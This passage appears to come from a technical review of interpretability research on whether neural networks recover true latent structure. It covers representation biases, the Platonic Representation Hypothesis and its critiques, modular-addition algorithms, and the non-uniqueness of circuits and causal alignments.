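Most of the new pictures came from changing a single weight in the evolved network, but Lehman and Stanley found that the network did not simply move that weight back and forth. In the skull test they checked, that weight was not among those that moved most. Adding spare neurons to the evolved networks made them forget more, even though the same weight was still available. The evolved skull network also forgot less on two targets drawn by an image-editing model, a smaller nose and a different open mouth, although some other targets of this kind worked less well.

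These tests detect entanglement better than fracture. A network with completely separate mechanisms for positive and negative x would pass, because training on one side would never affect the other. It would still be fractured, so it would have to learn every change of slope twice.

### Features that take up little of the representation

Looking at a network's activations can give the impression that it computes only some of the features it needs, even when it computes them all. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) discusses a small network trained to output two independent features of a string of binary inputs. One was an easy, linear function of the inputs and the other was highly nonlinear. The network computed both perfectly on new inputs. Yet in the layer just before the output, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in the activations and the hard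 one only about 5%.

The output layer can easily compensate for such a difference. Suppose one unit is 3 or −3 depending on the easy feature, and another is 1 or −1 depending on the hard one. The output layer can give both features equal influence by giving the second unit three times the weight. But the easy feature accounts for 90% of the two units' variance, so principal component analysis ranks it first, and a researcher who keeps only the top component loses the hard feature entirely.

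Comparisons between networks can go wrong in the same way. Representational similarity analysis tests whether the same pairs of inputs lie close together in both networks. The table gives the squared distances for the two-unit example and for networks that keep only one of its units.

| Inputs differ in | Both features | Easy feature only | Hard feature only |
|---|---|---|---|
| The easy feature | 36 | 36 | 0 |
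| The hard feature | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Both | 40 | 36 | 4 |

The distances in the network with both features correlate at 0.99 with those in the easy network and at −0.41 with those in the hard one. An analyst could conclude that the first network doesn't compute the hard feature. Lampinen and colleagues report the same pattern in trained networks. In some cases, networks trained on the same hard features looked less like one another than like networks trained on easier features.

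The gap arises partly because networks tend to learn easy features first. Training on the hard feature first narrowed it but did not close it. A network can also represent the same nonlinear feature in several quite different ways. To decide whether exactly one of a and b is true, it can detect "a without b" and "b without a", or it can detect "at least one" and "both". The first pair gives the same values when neither is true as when both are, and the second gives the same values for a alone as for b alone, so neither pair can be computed from the other. Lampinen and colleagues found similar biases in transformers and convolutional networks, and also found a bias towards features that were more common in the data.

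Unequal variance alone is compatible with premise 3, since a linear map can rescale the features, but it is a bigger problem for premise 4. Someone who already suspects that a network computes the hard feature can train a probe for it, but someone exploring without a list of candidate features may stop after finding the easy one. Interventions on the activations don't remove this problem, because researchers usually use the same variance-based methods to choose which features to test.

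Lampinen and colleagues use homomorphic encryption as an extreme example of a computation with unreadable representations. It lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. A toy version encrypts each number by cubing it and taking the remainder after division by 33. Then 2 becomes 8, and 4 becomes 31. Multiplying 8 by 31 gives 248, which leaves a remainder of 17, the code for 8, the product of 2 and 4. Real schemes support any calculation on data that an outsider cannot read. Like the elephants that Braun, Grant and Saxe drew in hidden activations, this example shows only what is possible. Such encryption is too slow for many purposes, and similar computational demands may push trained networks towards simpler representations.

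### Predicting orbits without Newton's laws

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested how a trained network generalizes when it learns a new task. They trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits, and it accurately predicted future positions even in new solar systems. They then fine-tuned it on a small dataset that gave the force on a planet at each point. A network that had learned Newtonian mechanics should have needed few examples, but this one predicted the forces poorly. When the researchers fitted formulas to its predictions, they got nonsensical laws of gravity that differed from one part of the data to another.

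Their more general method, the inductive-bias probe, works for any proposed set of states, such as the positions on an Othello board. The researchers create many small datasets that label each state 0 or 1 at random, and fine-tune a fresh copy of the network on each one. They then compare its predictions for inputs outside the dataset. Two sequences of moves that lead to the same board should get the same prediction, because the labels depend only on the board. Sequences that lead to different boards should often get different predictions. This second check is necessary because a network that always predicted 0 would pass the first.

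Vafa and colleagues found that networks trained on Othello tended to group boards by their legal next moves. This grouping is enough to predict the next move in a random legal game, but not the moves after it. In the zero-one-random process, the same kind of grouping would merge the histories 0 1 and 1 0.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the orbit result to the format of the data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate token, so at the start of training the network had no information about which bins were neighbours. Even after training, a linear probe recovered a token's coordinate with an R² of only 0.86, and a network can't calculate gravity accurately from imprecise positions.

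Liu and colleagues therefore trained transformers on the coordinates themselves, adding noise to the inputs so that small errors would not build up in long predictions. They then used linear probes to look for the gravitational force and for the measurements that define the planet's elliptical orbit. What the probes found depended on how many past positions the network could use.

| Past positions available | R² for force | R² for the ellipse |
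|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| 100 | About 0.9 | 0.998 |

We can see why from the equation of motion. If rₜ is the planet's position at step t, Δt is the time between steps and a is the acceleration due to gravity, then for short steps

rₜ₊₁ ≈ 2rₜ − rₜ₋₁ + a(Δt)².

The first two terms continue the planet's path in a straight line. A network given only two positions must therefore compute the acceleration, which is proportional to the force. With 100 positions, it can instead fit an ellipse to the past orbit and continue the curve, as Kepler did before Newton.

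The networks with the longer context predicted more accurately, so the more accurate networks were the ones with Kepler's variables rather than Newton's. An ellipse is a correct and sufficient description of the orbit of a single planet around a fixed sun. It would not be sufficient if a second star were added, but the law of gravity would still apply. As with the coloured square, whether these networks departed from the true structure therefore depends on which changes we want the latent variables to explain.

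This reply doesn't fully answer Vafa and colleagues. Linear probes show that the short-context network encodes the force, but not that it would use the force when learning a new task.

### Reading a board and relying on it

In 2023, Li and colleagues trained a transformer on sequences of Othello moves and found that probes could read the board from its activations. Neel Nanda then showed that a linear probe can do this if it labels each disc as belonging to the current player or the opponent, instead of as black or white. Li and colleagues also edited the encoded board, and the network's predicted moves changed to suit the new position, so the network was using the encoded board to predict moves. Several well-known studies seem to contradict the Othello result.

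This is compatible with a weak tendency to rely on the board when learning a new task. The earlier layer, whose units are 3 or −3 for an easy feature and 1 or −1 for a hard one, shows how. If we fine-tune a linear readout, starting from zero, on (3, 1) with the answer 1 and (−3, −1) with the answer −1, either feature explains both answers. Gradient descent ends at the minimum-norm weights, 0.3 and 0.1. For a new input (3, −1), where the features disagree, the output is 0.8, so the readout follows the easy feature. A probe trained on the hard feature would still read it perfectly. If legal moves take up more of an Othello network's activations than the rest of the board does, fine-tuning could favour them for the same reason, but this is still a conjecture.

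A network can also represent the right variables but compute them in a fragmented way. In Othello, a line of the opponent's discs changes colour when the player's discs enclose it at both ends. According to Kumar and colleagues, later analysis found that the Othello network approximated this single rule with a large collection of local ones. One of these assigned three particular squares to the opponent when a player had just moved to A4 and there were already discs on B4 and C4. The identifiability theorems don't address this fragmentation, because a network's activations could match the latent variables perfectly even if it computed them with hundreds of special cases.

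### Evidence from language models

No one can yet repeat the skull experiment on a large language model, because that would require a second model with the same behaviour and a known, well-organised interior. Kumar and colleagues therefore rely mainly on inconsistent behaviour as evidence. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials, but failed all three when the items were chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 got such questions right for every kind of object. Kumar and colleagues reply that it could still use separate mechanisms for different objects, just as the trained skull looks perfect from outside. That is possible, but then good behaviour can never count against the hypothesis, so testing the hypothesis requires evidence from inside the models.

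Nikankin and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models solve arithmetic problems with a collection of heuristics, many of which apply only to numbers in a certain range. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found that a Claude model added 36 and 59 along two parallel paths, one that estimated the approximate size of the answer and one that worked out its last digit. Neither path is the method taught in schools, but splitting a sum this way isn't necessarily a sign of a fractured representation, since each path does a different job. The same study found that some of the last-digit features were also active in very different contexts, including text that called for an addition without stating one. The model had therefore learned at least this part of arithmetic in a form it could reuse across contexts.

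## Whether independently trained networks agree, and what agreement shows

Nobody has a list of the true latent variables of photographs or text, so researchers can't check a large model's representations against them, but they can compare trained networks with one another. If networks with different designs and different data learn similar representations, the reason might be that their data come from the same world.

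In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that networks trained with different objectives, data and kinds of input are already converging on a shared statistical model of reality. A photograph and its caption derive from the same event, so a vision model and a language model should become more alike as each gets better at its own task. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. The hypothesis claims both that strong networks represent data in the same way and that their common representation reflects the reality behind the data. Nearly all the experiments test only the first claim.

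### Two measures of agreement

We can compare a vision model with a language model by checking whether photographs that lie close together in the vision model have captions that lie close together in the language model. We can't compare their activations directly because the models have different units, and often different numbers of them.

Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap does this by counting shared neighbours. For n pairs of photographs and captions, let N_A(i) be the k items nearest to item i in network A, and N_B(i) the k nearest in network B. The overlap is

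(1/n) Σ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k.

It equals 1 if all the lists of neighbours are the same, and averages k/(n − 1) if the networks are unrelated.

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) uses the inner products between all pairs of items. After centring each network's activations on zero, put these inner products in matrices K_A and K_B. Then

CKA = ⟨K_A, K_B⟩ / (‖K_A‖ ‖K_B‖),

where ⟨K_A, K_B⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries and ‖K‖² = ⟨K, K⟩. A CKA of 1 means that the two representations match up to a rigid map and a change of scale. For networks with a single unit, CKA is just the squared correlation between the two units.

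Suppose such a one-unit network, A, has activations of 0, 1, 3 and 4 on four pictures of cars, and 20, 21, 23 and 24 on four pictures of dogs. The table compares A with two other networks, listing the pictures in the same order.

| Network | Cars | Dogs | Overlap with A, k = 1 | Overlap with A, k = 3 | CKA with A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0, 1, 20, 21 | 3, 4, 23, 24 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| C | 0, 3, 1, 4 | 20, 23, 21, 24 | 0 | 1 | 0.98 |

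Network B gives every picture the same nearest neighbour as network A does, but mixes cars with dogs. Network C separates cars from dogs as A does, but arranges the pictures within each group differently. Either B or C could count as agreeing more with A, depending on the measure and on k, the number of nearest neighbours compared.

### The case for convergence

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that models that did well on more visual tasks had representations more similar to one another. They then compared vision models with language models on 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia, measuring the average share of an item's k = 10 nearest neighbors that two models had in common. Language models that predicted text better overlapped more with the vision models. The highest overlap was only 0.16 out of a possible 1, though chance would give about 0.01. They leave open whether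 the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons to expect networks to converge on similar representations. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for just a few, larger networks can get closer to the best solution, and a bias towards simple solutions narrows the choice further.

To explain what the networks converge on, they describe an idealised world made up of discrete events. Each event has exactly one picture and one sentence, and no two events share either. A contrastive learner sees pairs of observations and learns to tell those that occurred close together in time from random pairs. Under mild conditions, the best representation f satisfies

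f(x)·f(x′) = log [P(x, x′) / (P(x)P(x′))] + constant,

where P(x, x′) is the probability that the two observations occur close together. If thunder and lightning occur together eight times as often as chance would predict, their inner product is log 8, or about 2.1, plus the constant. The probabilities are the same for pictures as for sentences, so a learner trained on either ends up with the same inner products, and the two representations match up to a rigid map.

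This is a strong form of agreement, but the shared structure is only a table of which events tend to occur together. The formula gives the same value if thunder and lightning are swapped, so it can't show which causes the other. Huh and colleagues add that an "event" need not be a physical state of the world and can be a label for a set of matching observations.

Real pictures and sentences also don't match one to one. Most captions leave out most of the picture, and a sentence like "I believe in the freedom of speech" is hard to convey in an image. Huh and colleagues accept that such differences limit convergence. They also found that more detailed captions increased the overlap.

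### Agreement by chance

Larger models can score higher on some of these measures even when their representations are unrelated. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two causes. When the number of items is fixed, the CKA of unrelated representations rises with the number of dimensions. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score, and deeper models have more pairs of layers that could score high by chance.

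To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions so they no longer match the photographs, then repeat the comparison, including the search for the best layers. After many shuffles, they choose a threshold τ that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. They then replace each original score s with (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or with zero if s is below τ. Suppose a small model scores 0.40 with a threshold of 0.25, and a large one scores 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50. Both have a calibrated score of 0.2, so the large model's apparent advantage disappears.

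Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. As the language models became more capable, the networks agreed more on which items were neighbours but not on how far apart they were. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on local neighbourhoods. They found little evidence of global convergence after calibration, but they don't claim to have ruled it out.

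### Larger collections of pictures

Ten neighbours out of 1,024 items is about 1% of the collection, so two pictures can be neighbours just because both show cars. In a much larger collection, a vision model's nearest neighbour for a car might be another car in the same pose, while a language model's might be a caption about the same make of car. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison and found that, with ten neighbours, the overlap fell from 0.135 for 1,024 candidates to 0.008 for 15 million. The overlap stayed stable when the number of neighbours was always 1% of the collection.

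Pairs of vision models, and pairs of language models, kept much more of their agreement in the same large collections than vision-language pairs did, so the measure alone doesn't explain this collapse. To test whether short captions caused it, Koepke and colleagues also generated captions of up to 500 words. Agreement between vision and language models stopped rising at 100 to 250 words, well below the agreement between two models of the same kind.

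On a standard set of labelled photographs, CKA between a vision model and a language model was 83–92% as high as between two vision models. For representational similarity analysis, which here compared the full ranking of distances, the figure was only 51–58%. CKA depends mostly on the few directions in which the activations vary most, and these largely separate broad categories. Vision and language models are therefore somewhat like networks A and C, which both separate cars from dogs but differ in the order within each group.

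Koepke and colleagues also tested the original trend on 55 language models. Among the recent ones, those with better scores on reasoning benchmarks no longer agreed more closely with vision models. The trend partly continued when they measured ability by text prediction or common-sense sentence completion. They kept the vision models fixed, so better vision models might still allow closer agreement.

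### Neighbours, trees and distances

CKA covers the whole collection and depends on numerical distances, while neighbour overlap is local and depends only on which items are closest. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separates these two differences with a measure that covers the whole collection but does not compare numerical distances. The measure joins all the items in each network by a minimum spanning tree, the connected set of links with the smallest total length, and counts the links that two networks share. In network A, the tree is a chain from the first car to the last dog.

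After calibration, the overlap between trees generally rose with model size, as neighbour overlap did. You et al. then gave less weight to shared neighbours and links whose lengths differed between the networks. When a 10% difference in length removed about 60% of a link's contribution, 39% of the neighbour score and 35% of the tree score remained. Some loss was inevitable because the weights can only lower a score, but the rise with model size also weakened as the weighting became stricter. You et al. conclude that networks converge on relations between items at both scales, and much less on distances.

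Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that these studies reach different conclusions partly because their tests differ in strength. If two networks agree on every distance, they also agree on the order of the distances, and therefore on neighbours and trees, but none of these implications holds in reverse. The idealised argument for the Platonic hypothesis predicts agreement on every distance, but the main evidence for the hypothesis concerns neighbours.

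Shi and colleagues also found that the tree measure adds little. A minimum spanning tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour, and about 88% of the links that vision and language models shared were of this kind. The models shared more of the remaining links than chance would predict, but there was no established trend with size.

They attribute the collapse reported by Koepke and colleagues at least partly to scale. When a collection grows and k stays at 10, the ten nearest items get closer, so the test requires agreement on finer distinctions. In their experiment, the median overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 for 256 photographs to 0.0085 for 16,384. When k was a fixed percentage of the collection, the overlap was much more stable. This explains why the original study and the larger one got such different results, but it doesn't restore the stronger claim.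 Copies of a language model trained from different random seeds lost hardly any overlap in the same experiment, so agreement on fine distinctions is possible, but vision and language models mostly lack it.

The dispute over CKA is less settled. Shi and colleagues measured how closely CKA's ranking of models followed model size, on a scale from −1 to 1, before and after Gröger and colleagues' calibration.

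| Language models | Size trend of CKA before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

LLaMA-1's reversal is large enough to suggest that calibration can do more than remove a chance effect. The best score and the chance threshold may come from different pairs of layers. Suppose one pair scores 0.5 with a threshold of 0.1, and another scores less but has a threshold of 0.4. Calibrating the best score against the higher threshold leaves about 0.17, while using its own pair's threshold would leave 0.44. If the highest threshold grows faster with model size than the best score does, a rising trend can become a falling one. When Shi and colleagues used only the middle layers or only the last ones, with the original study's preprocessing, calibration did not change the trend's direction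 in any of the four families. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

Their own evidence is also limited. The LLaMA-1 trend rests on three model sizes, and even a perfect ranking of three models can easily arise by chance. Calibrating each pair of layers before choosing the best pair might have avoided the problem, but the LLaMA-1 trend was still −0.88, contrary to their prediction. In the middle layers of the BLOOMZ models, normalising the activations differently reversed the trends in both CKA and neighbour overlap. So the growth of neighbour agreement with model size, which survived calibration, may also depend on preprocessing.

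### Agreement about algorithms

Two networks might arrange their inputs differently and still solve a task the same way. Researchers have studied this most closely in modular addition, where numbers wrap around as they do on a 12-hour clock, so that 10 + 3 = 1.

In 2023 Nanda and colleagues found that small transformers can learn this task by placing the numbers on a circle and adding their angles. On the clock, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. The angles add up to 390°, which is the same direction as 30°, the position of 1.

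Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named this the clock algorithm and found similar networks that used a different one, the "pizza" algorithm, which averages the two points instead of adding their angles. The midpoint between 10 and 3 lies in the direction of 15°, and all other pairs that add up to 1 have midpoints on the same line through the centre. The network can therefore find the answer from the line, or the thin slice around it, that contains the midpoint. This fails for numbers opposite each other on the circle, because their midpoint is always the centre. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the same as that of 2 and 8, although the sums differ. Networks compensate by using several circles that arrange the numbers in different orders. In one network that added numbers modulo 59, a single circle gave 32.8% accuracy and three gave 91.4%.

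Unlike a clock network, a pizza network is less confident when the midpoint is near the centre, so its confidence depends on the difference between the two numbers. Zhong and colleagues found that a transformer with ordinary attention learned the clock algorithm, and one with fixed, uniform attention learned the pizza algorithm. Small changes in width or attention strength could switch a network from one algorithm to the other, and some networks ran several imperfect versions in parallel.

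McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, describe both as versions of a single, more abstract algorithm. They compare it with the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us identify a number from several remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. In the networks, each neuron responds to a group of answers that lie close together on its own circle. Each group narrows down the answer, and together the groups single it out. They found this pattern in transformers and simpler networks with up to four layers. In networks with several layers or learned input vectors, the number of circles grew only with the logarithm of the modulus, as their theory predicted.

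Two networks can agree in this way even when their neighbour overlap is zero. Suppose one network arranges the hours on a circle in order, and another arranges them in steps of five, as 0, 5, 10, 3, 8 and so on. The nearest neighbours of 0 are 1 and 11 in the first network but 5 and 7 in the second. The neighbour overlap with k = 2 is zero, although both networks could add by the same procedure. But the more abstract description omits details that affect behaviour, such as a pizza circle's poor performance on opposite numbers.

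### From agreement to truth

Agreement between runs of the same model is evidence for statistical identifiability, and Roeder and colleagues' theorem can explain some of this agreement. But the runs can agree and still be wrong, like the straight lines fitted to a parabola. To infer structural identifiability, we also need the premise that the networks would probably have disagreed if they had missed the true structure.

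Suppose networks that have found the true structure agree 95% of the time. If mistaken networks agree only 10% of the time, then agreement multiplies the odds in favour of the true structure by 9.5. But if mistaken networks share a bias and agree 90% of the time, agreement multiplies the odds by only 1.06.

Independently trained networks have much in common besides the world their data come from. Many learn from overlapping parts of the internet, use similar architectures and minimise similar losses. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often aim for human-like systems, and that the available hardware favours certain designs.

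An experiment by Shi and colleagues shows how much the training procedure alone can contribute to agreement. They trained pairs of linear autoencoders on data from the same source. Without a penalty on large weights, none of the 48 pairs at any finite sample size agreed closely on neighbours, distances or CKA. With the penalty, which contains no information about the data, pairs agreed reliably from about 4,000 examples upwards.

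The three reasons for expecting convergence don't show that networks recover the true latent variables either. A shared preference for simplicity could lead every network to the same wrong variables, as in Zhang and colleagues' example where z₁ and z₁z₂ made the tasks simplest. More tasks help only if they cover the whole latent structure, a condition Vafidis and Bhargava state when they relate their theorem to the Platonic hypothesis.

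Agreement between vision and language models is the most persuasive evidence, because pixels and words have so little in common. So far, though, the models agree mostly on broad categories. Their agreement could reflect human ways of classifying the world as well as the world's own structure, because people wrote the captions and chose which photographs to publish. Koepke and colleagues consider agreement on broad categories unsurprising, given the overlap in internet data.

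*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that there is also no settled account of what the networks are supposed to converge on. In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) argue that even close agreement would not establish what a representation is about. They draw on a problem raised by the philosopher Jerry Fodor. An internal state that becomes active for dogs, and also for horses in poor light, might represent dogs, sometimes incorrectly, or it might correctly represent "a dog, or a horse in poor light". Even if two networks shared this state, including its response to badly lit horses, their similarity would not show which of these it represents. Landau and Keren suggest looking at how the rest of the network uses the state, and how that use contributes to success or failure. Their objection is weaker against a modest version of the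 hypothesis, in which networks share a statistical model of their observations.

### Evidence that could separate the explanations

One way to test whether shared structure causes agreement is to vary that structure and keep everything else fixed. *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (Doshi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) does this with pairs of artificial languages. Each sentence is generated from a hidden tree with four levels of rules. The two languages share the upper levels, which represent meaning, but have different symbols and rules at the lower levels. Two sentences are translations of each other if they share the upper part of the tree.

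Doshi and colleagues trained separate transformers on the two languages and compared their representations of translated sentences. The representations were most similar in the middle layers, and more similar when the languages shared more levels. The architecture and training objective were always the same, so they can't explain why some pairs of languages produced more agreement than others. Doshi and colleagues also calculated a similar pattern for an ideal predictor, which computes probabilities for the upper levels from the words and uses them to predict the next word.

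Even here, similar neighbourhoods did not guarantee shared directions. A readout trained on one language works on the other only if both encode the same information along the same directions. Models trained on both languages encoded it this way when their data contained enough sentences that mixed the two.

The experiment shows that shared latent structure can produce agreement between separately trained networks, but not how much of the agreement between large models comes from it. Another test would keep the latent variables fixed and choose tasks that are simplest in terms of some mixture of them. If independently trained networks then agreed on the mixture, agreement would be weak evidence that networks have recovered the latent variables.

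Testing networks on changes that never occurred in training would also be informative. If the coin was always on the right in training, agents that all learned to run right would agree with one another, but they would all fail once someone moved the coin. In rendered scenes, researchers can move an object without changing its colour, or break a correlation that held throughout training, and check whether the networks still agree with the known latent variables and with each other. This is much harder for ordinary text, because nobody can change one cause of a sentence and observe what its author would have written instead.

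## Whether a network's internals have a single correct explanation

So far the uncertainty has been about the world, because nobody can observe the latent variables behind photographs, and different ones could have produced the same data. With a trained network, researchers can read every weight, run the network on any input and overwrite any activation. Premise 4 can still fail, because a list of weights is not an explanation. Interpretability researchers want a shorter description of how the network arrives at its answers, and several conflicting descriptions may meet their standards equally well. If so, researchers need stricter standards, and more data from the world would not help.

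### Every explanation of a tiny network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for such conflicts in networks small enough to search almost exhaustively. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computes exclusive or (XOR) without errors, giving 1 when exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is 1.

One common strategy is to find a circuit and then interpret it. Méloux and colleagues removed neurons and connections in every possible combination and ran what remained as a separate network. They found 85 circuits that still gave the right answer every time. For each neuron in a circuit, they looked for logic gates, such as AND or OR, that matched its activity, given the neurons that feed into it. The circuits had an average of 536 valid interpretations each, for a total of 45,543.

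A single neuron can have several interpretations, depending on which activations the researcher chooses to count as 1. In another XOR network, from the paper's appendix, one neuron is least active when both inputs are 1, more active when both are 0, and most active when they differ. With a threshold of 0.777, its value is 1 unless both inputs are 1, but with a threshold of 0.987 it already computes XOR.

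Different gates can also give the same output on every input that occurs. The same neuron receives signals from two others, which we can read as "not both" and "neither". Whenever "neither" is true, "not both" is also true, so a gate that computes the OR of the two signals always gives the same output as one that copies "not both". Either description meets the standard, which only requires a gate to match the activations.

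### Swapping internal states

The opposite strategy starts with a proposed algorithm and looks for it in the network. One algorithm for XOR computes P = "at least one input is 1" and Q = "the inputs are not both 1", then outputs 1 if both are true. To test whether a particular neuron stores P, researchers use an interchange intervention, which copies an internal state from one run into another.

Suppose the inputs are (0, 0), so that P is false, Q is true and the answer is 0. If we replace P with its value for the inputs (1, 0), which is true, the algorithm's answer changes to 1. In the network, we record the neuron's activation for (1, 0) and paste it into the run on (0, 0). If the network's output also changes to 1, the network and the algorithm agree on this test. With four possible inputs for each run, there are 16 such tests, and the interchange intervention accuracy is the share in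 which they agree. Perfect causal alignment means a score of 1 for every internal variable of the algorithm.

This is a much stricter test than a probe, because it checks how the network uses the stored value. Yet Méloux and colleagues found 159 perfect alignments in their main example after trying only two algorithms. The other algorithm detects "A without B" and "B without A", and outputs 1 if either is true. Both algorithms aligned perfectly with the same network, although neither algorithm's pair of internal variables can be computed from the other's.

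The totals overstate the disagreement somewhat. In the network from the appendix, four of 56 candidate formulas for XOR aligned perfectly. Two of them differ only in whether a neuron's active state stands for true or false, and the other two add a redundant step. A reader could reasonably call all four the same algorithm, but the same isn't true of the two algorithms in the main example.

Méloux and colleagues then repeated the search on many networks, varying their size and training.

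| Change | Interpretations of circuits | Causal alignments |
|---|---|---|
| Five neurons per hidden layer instead of two | Median rises from 38 to 910,000 | Median rises from 8 to 3,700 |
| Several logic gates to learn at once | Fewer, up to four gates | Fewer, up to four gates |
| Noise added to the training inputs | Mean rises from 107,000 to 285,000 | No significant change |
| Training continued to a loss of 0.00001 or less | No significant change | Slightly fewer algorithms |

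The counts of interpretations are lower bounds because the larger searches covered only circuits that left out at least 30% of the network. Among the networks with any valid explanation, none had exactly one interpretation of a circuit, and fewer than 2% had exactly one causal alignment. The effect of extra tasks is the most encouraging result for premise 4, because a network trained on more tasks has less spare capacity for alternatives, but the decline in alternatives levelled off after four gates.

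Méloux and colleagues argue against choosing between explanations by preferring the smallest circuit. They consider a single extra neuron a poor reason to reject a completely different explanation, and in their experiments simplicity did not single one out. They suggest requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's internal states, including a causal reason for ignoring the parts it leaves out.

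### Circuits in larger networks

Nobody can enumerate the circuits of a large network, but searching part of one can be enough to show that they are not unique. Méloux and colleagues trained a bigger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and searched only its last few layers, which had three neurons each. They found 3,209 circuits that reproduced those layers' output. If the earlier layers contain a valid circuit, it can be joined to each of these, so the whole network has at least 3,209 valid circuits.

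Redundancy is one reason to expect that more than one circuit can explain a language model's behavior. McGrath and colleagues (2023) found that when they disabled a component with a large causal effect, other components could make up for the loss. If either of two pathways is enough for a task, a circuit containing just one of them passes the usual test, whichever one it is. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that a component's causal effect can be well defined in such a case even though the claim that the mechanism is located there is not.

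*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that circuits are still not unique in Pythia language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tests this more exhaustively in pretrained language models from three families. For each question, the researchers took the group of neurons that a typical demonstration would report and tested every subset of it. Alternative circuits were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. The researchers also reached completely different conclusions about the same neurons depending on whether they disabled them by setting their activations to zero or by replacing those activations with ones from other inputs.

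A network's behavior sometimes has a single explanation if the standard for explanations is precise enough. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) studied how models complete sentences such as "Ana and Ben found a mango, and Ben gave it to", where the correct answer is "Ana". It examined attention heads, the components that move information between positions, in GPT-2 small and five models of the same design that differed from one another only in random seed. All six were at least 98.9% accurate. In each of the five, exactly one pair of the 144 heads was sufficient for the task, so a rule that picks the smallest sufficient set gave one answer. In GPT-2 small, no pair was sufficient, and the smallest sufficient set had three heads. However, the size of the smallest sufficient set depended on the threshold for counting as sufficient, and at a threshold of 0.95 it varied even between models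 that differed only in seed.

The answer also depends on the choice of units. According to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), circuits made of whole components recur across examples of a task, but circuits for different tasks largely consist of the same components. Circuits made of individual neurons are specific to a task but vary across its examples.

### When the map can be arbitrarily complicated

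Researchers rarely expect a variable to have its own neurons, so they use an alignment map, a reversible function that turns a layer's activations into new coordinates. They swap some of these coordinates between two runs, convert the result back into activations and run the rest of the network. The map is usually a rotation or reflection, which they find by gradient descent.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under five conditions, any algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with any network if there is no limit on the complexity of the map between them.

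1. The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for strings of text.
2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so no information is lost.
3. In every layer, some activation vector leads to each possible output.
4. The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to match the steps of the algorithm.
5. The network solves the task.

Roughly, the alignment works because the activations identify the input, so a sufficiently complicated map can compute any of the algorithm's variables from them. After a swap, the map only has to return an activation vector that produces the output the algorithm requires, and the third condition guarantees that one exists. The map itself can therefore carry out the algorithm's computation. Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting. The theorem doesn't imply that anyone could learn such a map from limited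 data.

They therefore tried to learn such a map for the task with Ana and Ben. Their algorithm uses one internal variable to record whether the giver is named first or second, then outputs the other name. Among four sizes of Pythia model, only the two largest, with 160 and 410 million parameters, learned the task. Yet nonlinear maps aligned the algorithm with models of every size, and the alignment was perfect even for untrained models with random weights.

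The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. A nonlinear map with eight layers scored nearly perfectly at every stage, including before training, while a linear map came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained model. In a smaller network that compared pairs of vectors, certain variables seemed easy to manipulate with linear maps in the early layers but not in the third. This difference disappeared with nonlinear maps.

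Some attempts failed. In the vector task, an algorithm that copied the first vector never scored much above 50%, probably because the nonlinear map was still not powerful enough. In the language task, the maps worked on new sentences with familiar names but failed on names absent from their training data. Testing a map on new content can therefore expose some spurious alignments.

A more common reply is to allow only linear maps. The theorem then no longer applies, but this restriction assumes that networks encode variables linearly, which is part of what interpretability researchers want to find out. Under its conditions, Roeder and colleagues' theorem gives a reason to expect linear agreement between models at the final layer, but it does not cover most other layers. Qian and Pehlevan trained a network whose cue was much easier to read with a nonlinear probe than a linear one. The dilemma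 in the paper's title is that a linear test could miss a variable that such a network really uses, while a sufficiently flexible test finds variables that no network uses.

Sutter and colleagues lean towards linear maps in the language task because the maps' scores rose with the model's accuracy, but they say they can't formalise this intuition. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy, so even they may learn part of the task. Researchers had the same argument about probes and didn't agree on a rule for how complex a probe may be.

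### When a sparse dictionary is unique

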